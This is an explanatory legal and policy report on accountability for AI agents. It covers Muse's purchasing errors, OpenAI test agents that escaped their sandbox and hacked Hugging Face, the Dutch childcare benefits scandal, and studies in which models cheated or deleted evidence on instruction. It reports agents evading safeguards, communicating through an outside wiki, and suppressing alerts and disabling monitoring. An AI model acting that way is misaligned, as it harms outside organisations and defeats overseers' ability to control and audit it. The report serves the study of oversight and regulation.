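Few people would go to court over £160. Yet if 1.8 million users each made two purchases a month and Muse got one in 1,000 wrong, users would lose £360,000 a month on 3,600 wrong purchases of £100 each. If the CMA found a breach, it could order Meta to compensate all the affected users, which no individual claim could do. But a court or regulator would first have to decide whether one mistake in 1,000 is careless, and nobody has set a standard for this, as Britain has for self-driving cars.

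The CMA would also have to spot the pattern of wrong bookings. It has a better chance than New York's enforcers did, because Muse's users know they are using an agent and can report problems through the regulators' online form. People whose emails Muse reads in someone else's inbox may never know it has read them. Meta's voluntary reports could also reveal the pattern, but they go to the ICO, so the two regulators would have to share what they learn.

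A spending limit would reduce the damage without anyone having to prove fault. In a trial supervised by the FCA days before Muse's launch, an AI agent bought nine small pizzas while Lloyds Bank enforced a maximum for each payment and each month. The agent never saw the customer's account details. Media Drum World points out that a card number given to an agent has no such limit built in. A connected limit like Lloyds's would have saved Knight Capital, but a limit high enough to allow a £160 flight would also let an agent book the wrong flight at that price.

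The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing product liability and has proposed treating software, including AI, as a product. Under that change, Meta could be liable for some kinds of harm even if it had not been careless. But product liability in Britain currently covers only injury and damage to private property, not purely financial losses such as a wasted ticket. Unless the reform extends to those losses, the woman with the 6:40 flight would still have to prove that Meta was at fault.

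## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in: agents used inside a company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents, as Meta is with Muse. British regulators heard about Muse before its launch because Meta wanted to offer it to the public. OpenAI had no customers for these agents, and it needed nobody's approval to run the test.

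### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Internal use means running an AI system only inside an organisation. AI companies often give their internal agents wider access to code and computers, and fewer safeguards, than their public products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, compares how American and EU laws treated internal use as of January 2026 and identifies three gaps.

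It can be unclear whether legal duties cover agents used inside a company. Many duties begin when a company offers a system to customers. Laws in California and New York do mention internal use, but they require some risk reviews only when that use is "extensive", and neither law defines the term. A company whose 200 engineers write code with an unreleased agent every day probably meets that threshold. It is much less clear whether a company does if a team of five runs 1,000 copies of the agent for a week of tests.

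**One-off assessments.** Regulators usually assess a product at a fixed point, such as its launch. An internal agent may never be launched, and its developer can keep training it on company code and connecting it to other agents. The company decides which changes are big enough to report, so it can treat each change as minor even if together they produce a very different agent.

**Information asymmetry.** Regulators can learn about a product on sale from complaints, press coverage and tests by outside researchers. They have none of these sources for an agent that only employees use, so they depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, for which companies must submit plans in advance.

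Because of these gaps, regulators need facts about internal systems to show that the law applies, but cannot demand those facts until they have shown it. For an internal agent, the facts may include how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and what staff use it for.

OpenAI's test is a borderline case of internal use. Kwon and Casper distinguish systems that already do useful work inside a company from systems that the company is still developing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, which looks more like development. Legislators have a good reason to regulate tests lightly, because a test in a sealed environment should not affect anyone outside, but that reason does not apply when the environment is not sealed.

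### What the law required in July 2026

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most advanced models. The table updates Kwon and Casper's comparison to December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026 | Yes, since January | No; due to start in January 2027 | Yes for general-purpose models, but the Commission could not yet impose fines |
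| Regular information about internal use | Confidential summary of the risks every quarter | Same | For purely internal models, mainly a general description of safety processes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code |
| How the authority finds the companies | No register | Developers must register every two years | Developers must notify the Commission of the most powerful models |
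| Protection for staff who report problems | Yes, for staff who deal with the risk of serious incidents | None in the Act | Under a separate EU law |

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe, and the break-in did neither. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

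The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt. But it exempts evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour, and KQED reads the exemption as covering OpenAI's test. This reading is open to challenge because OpenAI designed the test to measure how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

A shorter deadline would not have helped if the break-in did not count as an incident under the law. The deadline in SB 53 also runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

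The quarterly summaries would also have been slow. If OpenAI's summaries followed the calendar quarters, the first to cover the break-in would have been due around the end of September, by which time California's attorney general had opened an investigation. The summaries leave out the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither state has an independent way to check the summaries.

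SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, and KQED reports that legislators softened the second to overcome industry resistance. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but the work is not finished. Newsom has since signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

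### From the first statement to the lawsuit

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own agents did it |
| 4 August | Attorneys general of 15 states write to OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish reports |
| 9 September | US senator Richard Blumenthal writes to OpenAI's chief executive |
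| September | California opens a formal investigation and, at the end of the month, serves a subpoena |
| 12 November | Four non-profit organisations sue five AI companies |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face detected the break-in and stopped it without help from OpenAI or any public authority. It announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI might have disclosed the incident anyway, but it could hardly stay silent once Hugging Face had published its account.

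The coalition of state attorneys general (2026) was the first group of officials to publicly press OpenAI for answers. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the states thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They wanted it to stop the testing and protect employees who reported problems. They also demanded that it preserve its records. Investigators can only obtain logs that still exist. Their letter does not by itself compel OpenAI to answer.

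OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to review the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review. The review covered roughly the week of the break-in, and the investigators had a few days in OpenAI's offices. The review left out a separate incident, which continued after that week, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems.

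Fortune also described an episode that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose, in which its agents used a German wiki to communicate. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI two days later. He objected that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards was larger than OpenAI had disclosed, and that the company had reportedly restricted independent auditing.

The subpoena gave California more power than a letter, because a court can enforce it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, not only the Hugging Face break-in. *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (Grande, 2026) reports that at least one other authority had already subpoenaed the company over hacking risks. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued about six weeks after serving California's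 subpoena.

California had financial reasons to treat OpenAI leniently. The state's AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### More than 80 incidents

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents.

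An agent can escape its limits without doing harm outside the company, so the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks on other organisations. OpenAI may also have been reviewing some incidents, or using a stricter definition for the ones it published. California says it cannot tell, because OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents. New York's researchers had the same difficulty when they looked for employers' missing bias audits, because only the companies knew which audits were missing for a legitimate reason.

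California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

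Pusateri also objected that the state was targeting OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI companies have found (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. In a longer statement, OpenAI said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (quoted in Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

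California and OpenAI could both be partly right, because a company can brief officials several times without giving them a full list of incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations in the state's complaint.

### Why California sued under older laws

Bonta's complaint relies on two general laws that long predate AI agents. One of them, California's Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The first claim concerns what OpenAI told the public, so it does not depend on whether an agent's escape counts as an incident under SB 53.

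The second law concerns public nuisances, meaning harms that affect a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim lets the state seek changes before anyone dies because a hospital's computers have failed. But a judge would have to weigh the benefits of AI research against a risk that nobody can measure well. OpenAI can point out that most of the feared attacks, such as those on power grids, have not happened.

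Both laws help California get around the circular problem, because the state can investigate without first knowing how much computing power OpenAI used or whether its internal use was "extensive". Officials can act if OpenAI does business in California and they suspect an unfair practice. British regulators had the same advantage with Muse.

The penalties are harder to predict. The state wants $2,500 for every violation it proves from each of the two OpenAI organisations it has named. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $400,000, less than the top salary for a senior technical employee at a leading AI company's European offices. Investigators at Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. If each action were a violation, the maximum would be $88 million.

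California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court to order changes to how the company works. The order could matter most. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards.

The non-profits that sued four days earlier also used the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which partly answers OpenAI's objection that California singled it out. However, private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they themselves lost money or property. A charity whose systems no agent has touched may struggle to show this.

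### Hacking law and intent

KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had intentionally carried out the break-in. He said it would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. But the question assumed intent, which prosecutors would find hardest to prove against OpenAI.

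Federal computer break-in offences generally require a person to have intentionally or knowingly accessed a computer without permission. One offence covers reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. A person may therefore not be guilty if her software enters a system she never meant it to reach.

OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack, but only within the test. An agent may have planned the break-in in some sense, but it is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. A company generally commits this kind of crime through an employee who has the required state of mind. Prosecutors would therefore need to find someone at OpenAI who knew the agents were entering other organisations' systems and let them continue.

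The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents were escaping in the weeks before the break-in. Which of the two it was could decide a criminal case. An employee who missed a warning was careless, but if she realised what it probably meant and avoided checking, prosecutors could argue wilful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. This is good evidence of carelessness, but it does not show that anyone wanted or knowingly allowed the break-in.

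Fortune reported that researchers who examined the wiki episode thought OpenAI employees had probably noticed the agents' activity and shut them down. If that happened before July, some staff already knew that agents could communicate through outside websites. But the shutdown would also be evidence that staff did not want the agents on the wiki.

This is a legal gap, because hacking law is meant to keep intruders out of other people's computers, and Hugging Face suffered an intrusion whether or not a person intended it. Legislators could remove the requirement of intent, but that would criminalise people whose computers spread a virus without their knowledge. A better model is the rule that the SEC enforced against Knight Capital, which punished inadequate controls regardless of intent. A similar rule could require AI companies to contain agents during tests and punish inadequate containment.

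A second incident shows what such a rule might cover. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent running on an internal research model allegedly escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until people intervened. OpenAI's alarm, like Knight's limit, seems not to have been connected to an automatic shutoff.

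### Does the EU exempt research that harms outsiders?

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The break-in happened during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

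The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that reaches the internet is clearly in the real world, but OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a simulation. The definition, which suits a company deliberately trying out its product on the public, therefore fits an accidental escape badly.

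The European Commission has a better argument under the rules on general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires developers to manage the most serious risks over a model's whole life and report serious cybersecurity breaches. KQED reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, which implies that Sol was already on sale. If so, testing Sol was not pre-release testing.

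The Commission's case would be weaker for the unreleased research model, which OpenAI says was primarily involved. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines may help, because they treat the models that a developer builds from one large initial training run as a single model with a single lifecycle. If Sol and the research model came from the same run, OpenAI's duties for Sol might extend to the research model. Only OpenAI knows whether they did, so the Commission again depends on the company to learn whether it has the power to demand information.

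Kwon and Casper doubt that companies can rely much on the Act's other exemption, for systems that exist solely for scientific research. They argue that a system which speeds up the development of commercial models serves a product, even if its users are researchers. They also read the testing exclusion as ending once a company starts using a system, whether internally or with customers. On that reading, a coding agent that OpenAI's engineers use every day would not be exempt just because it has never been sold. It would be less clear whether the Act covers an agent that OpenAI's staff use only in California, since the Act mainly concerns systems that companies sell or use in the EU.

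The Commission has pursued the matter despite the research exemption. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

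An investigation would face difficulties besides the exemption. The Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in, so OpenAI could contest a fine for what happened in July. The Commission would have a stronger case over later incidents, or over anything that OpenAI should have reported after that date. The AI Office would also have to assign some of its few technical staff to the investigation.

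### How officials learned what they know

Most of what officials know about the break-in came from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face noticed the attack and had the skills to trace it, but many victims would miss an attack or be unable to trace it. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the public learned of it only in September. A small company or a local council might never realise that the intruder was an AI agent.

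OpenAI's voluntary reports gave outsiders 27 incidents to examine, and California used some of them as evidence in its complaint. Seeing OpenAI's reports quoted against it could make other companies more cautious about publishing their own. KQED noted in July that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the lack of disclosures from the others did not mean they had had no failures.

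However, the state objects mainly to the reports that OpenAI did not make and to its earlier assurances about safety. A court could encourage disclosure by treating a prompt, complete report as a reason for leniency, as federal prosecutors did when Cruise investigated itself. That works only if companies expect officials to discover incidents they hide. Mandatory reporting would reduce the incentive to stay silent, because hiding an incident would be illegal.

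The outside investigators could see evidence that was closed to the public, but only with OpenAI's permission, just as Cruise's lawyers had depended on Cruise. They were well qualified to judge what the agents had done, but they could not establish how often agents did such things, because they did not choose which period to examine. A regulator could fix this by appointing the investigators and letting them decide which logs to read.

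California learned from OpenAI that there had been more than 80 incidents, roughly three times as many as the public knew about. It is unclear whether the number came from the subpoena or from the company's briefings. The state did not get the details that would show which incidents were dangerous. Employees could have supplied some of those details, but California accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. SB 53 protects only staff whose job deals with the risk of serious incidents, which could leave out an engineer who comes across an escaped agent while doing other work.

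None of these methods gave an authority the power to stop the tests quickly. California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise, but Bonta sued 126 days after the agents' last recorded action in the break-in and still has to persuade a judge. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless outsiders oversee it, Tom's Hardware reports in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. OpenAI itself paused training after an agent got past several safeguards. The White House responded with an agreement in which the leading companies promised "robust internal controls", but NPR notes that it is not binding.

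Outside oversight may become harder as agents improve. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can remove evidence of its actions, even a cooperative company may hand over incomplete records. Regulators would need logs that the agent cannot alter and the company cannot secretly edit.

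Ho thinks the lawsuit could show what happened through discovery, the process in American civil cases that lets each side demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the whole industry, but Myrow points out that such inquiries can take years. She adds that court cases reveal less if the parties settle before trial. OpenAI has a reason to settle if its records are embarrassing, and California might accept in return for stronger safeguards. The public might then never learn about the more than 50 incidents that OpenAI has not reported, unless the settlement also required it to publish its list.

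## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: when the state is the deployer

In the earlier cases a public authority tried to control a company, but in the Netherlands the organisation that needed controlling was the state. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. For part of that time it used software to choose which claims to investigate. The software only scored applications and officials acted on the scores, so it was not an AI agent. But any government that gives such work to agents will depend on the same checks that took years to stop the Dutch tax office.

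### Repaying everything for one missing receipt

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare. The tax office pays it in advance, and parents must later prove what they spent. The office interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not account for part of the cost had to repay the whole year's allowance.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers 80% of it, and a mother can prove only €9,500 of her payments. A proportionate rule would entitle her to €7,600, so she would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing reading of the law that officials applied, she would repay the full €8,000. Officials also labelled many parents' conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent, and then refused them the usual payment plan.

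*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, in De Dagelijkse Standaard, reports a ruling by a court in The Hague on what this did to one family. The tax office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It took the mother's housing and healthcare benefits to pay the debt. In 2017 it began seizing part of her wages, which left her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718, and it continued until 2022. She said she lost her home twice, and the state did not dispute it. The court held the state liable to her three children as well, because officials should have foreseen the effect on the whole family. It called the case exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on the ruling.

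Courts have also removed more than 3,500 children from affected families since 2005, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*. A more recent estimate, in EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing*, is nearly 5,000. Only about 5% have returned. An official committee concluded in 2025 that the scandal played a large part in many of these removals, but nobody knows how many, because the government has not agreed to review the files one by one.

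### What the software did and what people did

In 2013 the tax office introduced a model that gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the software did not show them why an application had scored highly. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI's suggestions may come to rubber-stamp them. An official who could not see the reasons for a score had little basis for disagreeing with it.

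The tax office separately kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters for more than six years, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

An example shows how the software and the law combined. Suppose there are 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign families, all honest, and 5% of each group have lost a receipt. If the software leads officials to check 10% of the Dutch families and 30% of the foreign ones, they will find 50 Dutch families with a missing receipt and 150 foreign ones. The extra 100 are due to the software. Because of the all-or-nothing rule, every family found with a missing receipt owes €8,000 instead of €400. If the score had been fair but the rule the same, officials would still have ruined honest families, but in equal proportions.

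Officials also did much of the damage without using the model's risk scores. In 2014 they stopped the allowances of parents who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven, because they suspected the agency. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five kinds of wrongful treatment that the state now looks for when it decides whether officials were biased against a parent. These are stopping the allowance without looking at the individual case, demanding too many documents, running a "zero tolerance" investigation, failing to ask for missing information, and cutting the allowance over a trivial irregularity. Officials could do any of these to a family the model had never flagged.

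### "Nobody decided to discriminate"

Splitting the work between software and staff made it easy to argue that nobody had decided to discriminate. An official could truthfully say that she opened a file because of its score, and a programmer could say that he had supplied only one factor among many. Such arguments carry weight in criminal law. In January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open an investigation, partly because Dutch law makes the state immune from prosecution and partly because they saw no sign that individual officials had knowingly committed a crime.

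The Dutch Data Protection Authority, an independent regulator, could apply data protection law to the tax office without finding a culprit, because it asked whether the office had needed data on dual nationality. It concluded that the office did not need the data to assess claims, fight organised fraud or score risk, according to Enforcement Tracker. The office should have deleted the data in January 2014. In May 2018 its system still held the second nationality of more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator's chairman said that processing "with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination, IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports.

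The regulator announced a €2.75 million fine in December 2021. It set aside its policy, which normally limits fines to €1 million per breach, because the breach was so severe (Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*). The responsible minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, called the fine "very painful" and did not contest it, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *NL* (2021).

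In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax office another €3.7 million for the blacklist. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* says the list had no basis in statute and many entries were wrong. The tax office had its own privacy supervisor but did not involve them early enough when it created the list.

### How the truth came out

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began representing the Eindhoven parents after they lost their allowances in 2014. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in August 2017. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, spent years asking ministers for documents, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published what they found. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report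 of 17 December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one.

As early as March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits service, wrote a memo saying the office had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation and signed the ministry's letter.

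Parents cannot choose a different tax office, whereas a borrower can try another lender and Muse's users can delete it. The state also wrote the law that its officials applied so harshly, and it set the budget of the regulator that later fined it. Control therefore depended on parts of the state checking one another, and for years they mostly failed. Parliament had passed the strict law and called for tougher action on fraud. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed lost.

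### Compensation in 2026

The state had assessed all of the more than 69,000 compensation applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter in the records of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. Recognised parents received an average of about €40,400, and payments totalled just over €1.7 billion, according to official answers to the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026). These figures imply about 42,000 recognised parents, far more than the 26,000 families first counted. About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000. Families that used every scheme received an average of about €117,500 in money and support, not counting claims for further damage, according to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer.

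Those further claims, for losses such as a home or a business, are taking the longest to resolve. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had made one, and the ministry expects about 26,000 in all. The ministry says the original committee would have needed another 10 to 20 years, and it now aims to finish by the end of 2027. After six months, its new online route had dealt with just over 500 parents, about 75 of whom had signed a settlement.

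Financial penalties have had little effect on the state. The two data protection fines add up to €6.45 million, or about €150 for each recognised parent, and the money moved from one public account to another. Parents can also claim penalty payments when the state misses a deadline, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive. Taxpayers, including the victims, pay the state's fines, whereas a company's owners bear the loss when it is fined.

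People also disagree about who was a victim. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had been compensated although they were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). That would be nearly half of all recognised victims. NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The ministry calls the account incorrect and incomplete.

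The dispute concerns parents who lost their allowance, supposedly for not answering letters. The state could not show that it had sent the letters, and some parents qualified for compensation partly for that reason. Mailing records exist, but the ministry says they show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. It refuses to reassess anyone, partly because it promised parents certainty. Whoever is right, a deployer cannot reliably tell whom it wronged if it cannot reconstruct its decisions ten years later.

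Parliament has continued to press the government. In March 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Finance replied by letter to a finance committee that had asked for a fuller response to a report by the government's audit service.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Some lawyers fear that a government run by AI agents would lose people like Palmen. Schneier on Security's *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* points out that a president's orders have little effect until public servants change what they do. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists why American officials sometimes resist. The law protects them from dismissal if they refuse an illegal order, a later government may prosecute them if they obey one, and they have their own moral and political commitments. Agents have none of these reasons to resist unless somebody builds in a substitute.

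Officials also leak and testify. Lawfare cites the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which became public because people inside the government spoke up. An agent built to protect government secrets would not leak or testify by default, so leaders might give it their most controversial work. Agents could also finish an unlawful operation before a court had time to stop it. *AI-enabled coups* goes further, arguing that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and that sufficiently advanced AI would remove that need.

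*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example close to the Dutch case, in which AI agents at the US tax authority could choose political opponents for audits and leave no record of a conscious decision that a court could examine. In the Dutch case, by contrast, a parliamentary committee could question tax officials under oath.

The number of people involved matters too. Suppose an unlawful policy needs 100 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If 100 copies of the same model do the work and all react identically, the chance is 2%. Real officials are less independent than the first case assumes. The Dutch officials shared managers and an interpretation of the law, and most of them went along with the policy for years. Palmen's objection alone did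 not stop it, but her memo later gave parliament proof that she had warned the office in 2017.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people behave worse when they delegate to machines, and whether machines refuse less often than people do. In the first main study, 597 people in the United States saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time earned the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program in one of three ways.

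| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

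A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated. People cheated most when they could get the result without stating the method. A minister who tells an agent to recover more money from fraudsters is in much the same position as a participant with the dial.

The next study compared human and machine agents that received the same kind of written instructions. In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the machines were more likely to comply. Across this task and a second one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by complying. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

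Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's own message, worked best. With general reminders about honesty, most of the models still cheated in most cases on the die-roll task. This is awkward for governments, because the official who would have to add the ban may be the one giving the improper order.

The participants were playing for cents and risked nothing by cheating, so the percentages cannot predict how officials would behave. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and their developers have since replaced all four.

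Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models in January 2026 as agents monitoring staff messages at a fictional company. An employee who had found evidence of fraud wrote that he was bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive then told the agent to delete the employee's messages. The models complied in 105 of 160 runs, ten per model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 complied every time, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour. But refusing falls short of raising the alarm, and only GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The scenario is also so lurid that some models may have recognised it as a test.

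Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested in both experiments, carried out 98% of the requests to cheat at die rolls and none of the orders to hide a violent crime, so a model's refusal in an obvious case is poor evidence of how it will act in a subtle one. An order to stop the allowances of 232 families looks like ordinary casework. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is closer to this problem. It gives agents innocent-looking requests that could lead to a breach of EU law, checks their actions against the legislation, and examines whether quoting the law to them helps them comply.

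### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

The main reply to these fears is that a government can demand agents that refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes work should obey their users only within the law. Current law places no duties on AI systems, so legislators would have to make agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation, treats this separation of duties from legal personhood as the proposal's central innovation.

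O'Keefe and colleagues think that governments have the greatest need for agents that follow the law, because fines and lawsuits restrain governments least. Legal immunities often protect the state and its staff. In the United States, Congress could refuse to fund agents for policing, prosecution or surveillance until the government had shown, by a test Congress specified, that the agents follow the law. This would be a form of advance approval, with Congress as the licensing body.

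The Dutch case supports part of this proposal. An agent that refused to use nationality without a legal reason would have blocked, from the start, one form of discrimination that human officials did not. But a law-following agent would probably have enforced the all-or-nothing rule, because the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Palmen criticised her office's conduct while the court still upheld that reading of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list legal uncertainty as an open question. They also ask whether requiring such agents would interfere with a president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the executive decides what the law means, its agents might refuse very little.

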